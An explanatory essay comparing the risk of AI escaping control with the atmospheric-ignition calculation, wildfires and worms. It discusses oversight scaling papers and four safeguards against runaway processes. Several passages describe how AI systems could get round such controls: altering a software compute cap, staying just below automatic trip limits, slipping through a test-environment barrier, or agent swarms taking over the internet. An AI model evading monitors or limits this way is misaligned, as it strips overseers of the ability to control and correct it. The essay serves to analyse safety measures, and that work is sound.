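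In other ways AI is easier to stop and to study than fire. A model stops as soon as its computer loses power, whereas the Calf Canyon Fire smouldered under snow for months. Engineers can also save a copy of a model and run it repeatedly in the same situation to find out what went wrong, which is impossible with a wildfire.

Large AI models are also easier to contain because of their size. The Slammer worm was only 376 bytes long. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training sets), each taking up one byte, would take more than two hours to send over a gigabit-per-second connection, and it would need a lot of specialised chips to run at a useful speed. But a model with ten billion parameters would take only 80 seconds to send and can run on a good home computer. Cutting the power is therefore a strong safeguard against a system that needs a data centre, but a much weaker one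 against small models whose copies nobody has tracked.

### Could an atomic bomb set fire to the air?

Physicists on the American atomic bomb project once used a calculation to settle whether a process could run away and destroy the world. In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer gathered some of them at Berkeley to discuss whether a bomb was possible. One of them, Edward Teller, feared that the heat of a bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If that fusion released enough heat to make more nuclei fuse, the whole atmosphere could burn.

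According to Diario Las Américas' *La lección que la inteligencia artificial no quiere aprender*, Oppenheimer took a train to a lake in Michigan to discuss the problem with his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, fellow physicist Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations, and Teller soon accepted that the air would not ignite. Work on the bomb continued throughout, but the physicists had dealt with the question long before they tested a bomb in July 1945.

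In August 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote the fullest report on the subject. As in a chemical reactor, the outcome depends on whether heating outpaces cooling. In air, fusion would supply the heat, and hot electrons would lose it by giving off radiation. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it would escape.

Where the three physicists were unsure, they chose the more dangerous assumption. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they collided with enough energy, and that all the energy would stay where the reaction released it. Even so, the air in their calculations always lost energy faster than it gained it. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter, to a low of about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees. At that point fusion would replace only about 63% of the energy the air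 was losing.

A safety factor of 1.6 is not large for a calculation on which all life depends, and the report called its fall "disquieting". But no bomb could have heated enough air to that temperature. In a small ball of air, the particles that fusion produces would fly out before they had given up much of their energy. The ball would have to be about 57 metres in radius, which means heating about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At the temperature in question each has an average energy of 15 million electronvolts (MeV), and splitting every atom in a kilogram of uranium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV. To heat the nuclei alone, a bomb would therefore have to split

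(4 × 10³¹ × 15) ÷ (5 × 10²⁶) ≈ 1.2 million kilograms

of uranium. The Hiroshima bomb split about one kilogram.

Another safeguard was that, in a large ball of hot air, radiation would collide with electrons on its way out and carry off more of their energy. The report estimated that this would become important once the reaction had spread about 100 metres. According to the report's summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, this effect "will make a chain reaction in air impossible".

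The three physicists were more cautious on the last page. They wrote that it would be unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but allowed a "distant" possibility that the air could burn in some less simple way. Because their argument was complex and had little experimental support, they recommended more work. They also warned that a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through its shock and radioactive contamination.

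Later work strengthened this conclusion. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that igniting the oceans would require about 20 times more deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, than they contain. It would also require a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons, compared with about 50 megatons for the largest ever tested.

### Was there ever a three-in-a-million chance?

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an account of the scare based on a conversation with Compton. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

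Bethe was right about the air, but people can still ask how likely such a calculation is to be wrong. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that its designers expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the fuel as almost inert. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died months later.

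Suppose one in 1,000 calculations that rule out a disaster contains a serious mistake, and the disaster would happen in one in 100 of those cases. The overall risk is then one in 100,000, more than three times Compton's supposed limit. Checking a calculation independently can therefore reduce the risk more than refining its answer. In 1951, before the first test of a hydrogen bomb, Teller asked the physicist Gregory Breit to redo the whole calculation from the beginning.

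### Can anyone make such a calculation for AI?

Some writers want people to treat warnings about AI with the same discipline. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* applies this to a September 2026 warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. The article says that the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability.

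That is true, but the ignition case doesn't clearly put the burden of proof on people like Amodei. In 1942 Teller's colleagues took him seriously without proof that the air would burn, and they had to satisfy themselves that it wouldn't. If AI companies followed that example, they would have to show that their systems couldn't take over the internet.

AI researchers would find this hard. The physicists didn't know how often nitrogen nuclei would react, but they knew roughly how large the nuclei were, which gave them an upper limit on the reaction rate. They could show that the air was safe even at that limit. Nobody has a comparable limit on what an AI system could do with a given amount of computing power. Burtsev's reproduction number for AI research is the closest equivalent to the ratio of gains to losses, but estimates of the loop's strength still rely partly on engineers' opinions of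 how much AI helps them.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes a "Compton constant", the probability that a very powerful AI escapes human control. It gives Compton's limit as three in 100,000, ten times Buck's figure, and calls the story apocryphal. The paper models oversight as a contest between an AI system and a weaker overseer, and measures how often the overseer wins as the gap in ability grows. It tests this method in simplified games and says that more realistic tests are needed before the results could serve as an estimate of the real risk.

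The paper adds that people also need to know how often they take the risk. If the chance of losing control is *p* each time and they take it *n* times, the chance of keeping control throughout is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1%, taking the risk once a year for ten years leaves a 90% chance of still being in control. Taking it once a month over the same period leaves a 30% chance. This formula assumes that *p* stays the same, but *p* would rise if AI systems improved faster than their overseers, and fall if people learned from near misses.

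*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) takes a different approach, with a mathematical model of AI research that has an exact threshold. In one example, AI ability, A, would become infinite within a finite time if all research effort went into improving it. Moving more and more of the effort into oversight prevents this, and A grows exponentially instead. But the example also assumes that oversight gets harder to improve as it advances, so that oversight capability, S, grows at the rate

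θ × A ÷ S

where θ is the share of effort that goes into oversight. Even as θ approaches 100%, S eventually grows only in proportion to the square root of A. Each further 100-fold gain in AI ability then brings roughly a tenfold gain in oversight. A proof that AI would not explode, even a correct one, would therefore not show that people could keep up with it. The paper notes that using the ratio of S to A to judge whether oversight is adequate is an assumption of the model. Nobody has measured how quickly oversight research really gets harder, and the result depends on it.

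### Four safeguards

Reactors, forests and stock exchanges have safeguards that people might copy for AI. Each safeguard depends on conditions that AI may not meet, especially if the AI adapts.

The best ones use negative feedback, as the TRIGA reactor does when its fuel heats up and slows the reaction. The feedback has to grow stronger as the process grows, and it has to act faster than the process. A company could build something similar by making its AI agents share a fixed amount of computing power. Suppose each agent starts 1.5 new ones on average before it finishes, but the number falls as the system fills up:

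*k* = 1.5 × (1 − N ÷ 1,000)

where N is the number of agents running. When N reaches about 333, *k* is 1 and the number stops growing, although nobody has intervened. This can still work when agents adapt, as long as they can't get computing power elsewhere. If the limit is only a setting in software, an agent might find a way to change it. The company might also raise the limit itself because it wants more work done. Uranium can't alter its own fuel rods, and nobody running a TRIGA reactor would profit from removing the feedback.

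A firebreak stops a runaway process with a gap that the process can't cross, and the gap has to block every route. A firebreak's great advantage is that it is already there when trouble starts, so nobody has to notice the trouble in time. According to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*, OpenAI's test environment was supposed to have such a barrier, but it didn't hold.

Adaptation makes separation less reliable, especially when the adaptive process can predict where a barrier will fail. Suppose a building has 1,000 doors and one is unlocked. Someone who tries doors at random and forgets each attempt needs 1,000 tries on average to get in. Remembering the attempts cuts the average to about 500. Someone who can guess which door the staff tend to forget may need only a few tries, and can then tell everyone else. People can respond by putting several different barriers one after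 another, as doctors do when they combine antibiotics. They can also leave out connections altogether, but an AI agent with no connections can do far less useful work.

Automatic trips shut a process down when a measurement passes a limit. They need a measurement that reliably indicates trouble, and stopping must be safe, which it wasn't at Chernobyl. When many machines react to one another, a stop may have to apply to all of them, like the trading pause that helped end the 2010 crash. For AI agents, a trip could respond to spending, network traffic or the number of agents running.

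False alarms are a problem even when nothing adapts. Suppose a company runs 10,000 AI tasks a day, one of which is dangerous, and the trip wrongly stops 1% of the harmless ones. Staff then see about 100 false alarms for each real one, and may begin to restart tasks without investigating.

A process can adapt to the limit meant to stop it. In January 2016, Chinese stock exchanges introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes if a leading index moved by 5%, and closed the market for the day if it moved by 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four days. Traders who expected a halt had a reason to sell before trading stopped, which pushed prices down towards the limit. Regulators dropped the rule that week. An AI system that learned where a limit was could instead stay just below it. This could happen without any plan on the system's part if developers selected models that didn't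 set off alarms during training. An automatic cutoff is harder to defeat if it measures something the system needs, such as electricity, instead of how the system describes its own actions.

Spare response capacity is the most flexible of the four because it doesn't depend on predicting how the process will behave. An idle fire crew can go wherever a fire starts. The capacity has to be close by, with people who have the authority to act, and someone has to pay for it even when it isn't being used.

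Human oversight is also hard to expand as fast as AI. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each produce 50 pages of code a day, and one person can check 100 pages a day. The company needs 500 people to check everything. Doubling the number of agents may take minutes, but the company would then need to hire and train 500 more people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says its authors know of no research on how to scale up human oversight to such large volumes of AI output. Companies could use AI to do the checking, but a checker built on the same model might overlook the same mistakes. If the process adapts, responders also have to keep learning, because practice with one incident may not prepare them for the next.

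### Bombs, piles, waterfalls and goats

Many people in 2026 compared the fear of AI to the fear of the atomic bomb in the 1940s, according to The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New*. The comparison fits scientists' alarm at their own invention and governments' reluctance to slow down while rivals continue. It is less useful as a guide to regulation. Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, which summarises a Foreign Affairs essay, points out that governments can track nuclear material much more easily than the components of AI. States also built nuclear weapons and control them tightly, whereas private companies build most AI and sell it for use in almost every industry.

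Another comparison concerns the moment when control is lost. *Is AI becoming feral?* (Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez) quotes a Guardian headline that asked whether warnings of uncontrollable AI were coming true and included the words "We're plausibly close to crossing the line". One way to picture such a line is Fermi's 1942 pile, where moving a control rod slightly took the reaction from dying out to sustaining itself. The pile shows how a process can become self-sustaining without looking very different at first, as AI research might if its reproduction number passed 1.

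But Fermi's team stayed in control when they crossed that line in 1942. They did it on purpose, delayed neutrons gave them time to react, and they could measure how close they were, which nobody can yet do for AI. The comparison is more worrying in another respect, because the people who would have suffered from a mistake had no say in whether to take the risk. Northern Public Radio's *This Week in Illinois History* (2021) says that city and university officials knew nothing of the experiment.

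A river above a waterfall gives a better picture of a point of no return. Suppose someone can row at most 2 metres per second, and the current gets faster towards the edge. Once the current is faster than that, the boat will go over however hard they row upstream. This point can be a long way from the edge, where the water still looks calm. Similarly, people could lose control of AI well before any harm occurs. But the analogy understates how much people can still influence. A rower can't slow the river, while the speed of AI development depends largely on how much companies spend and whether they pause. A waterfall also has a fixed location that can be mapped, whereas researchers disagree about whether AI has a comparable edge.

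Ravetz and his two Oxford colleagues prefer to call AI potentially *feral*, meaning once tame but now out of control and worse than wild. They mention goats that people brought to islands, where the animals escaped and destroyed the vegetation. They also apply the word to printing. Gutenberg wanted to replace handwritten books, but within decades Martin Luther and other reformers were using cheap pamphlets to spread ideas that fed political revolt. Rulers later brought some of this under control, and King James I commissioned an English Bible for the whole Church of England.

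The word suits technologies that people introduce for a good reason and then can't easily withdraw. But it covers both goats, which react to hunters, and printing presses, which don't react to anyone. That makes it less useful for choosing a safeguard, because a fence has to account for goats that look for gaps, while a law on printing has to account for the people who use the presses.

Ravetz and colleagues warn that trying to control a feral system can make it more dangerous. A hurried fix to an AI system, for example, might move the bad behaviour somewhere less visible. They recommend paying attention to weak signs of trouble, listening to critics, and making changes that people can monitor and reverse. This advice is sensible when there is time to follow it, but a worm like Slammer would have finished spreading before a cautious trial of a reversible measure was complete.

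"Feral" may also make the problem sound more permanent than it is. In the Galápagos, conservationists removed well over 100,000 goats from several islands. The last animals were wary and hard to find, so hunters released goats fitted with radio collars, which sought out the others. Feral goats can also feed themselves and breed without people, while the largest AI systems still need people to build their data centres, supply the electricity and pay the bills.
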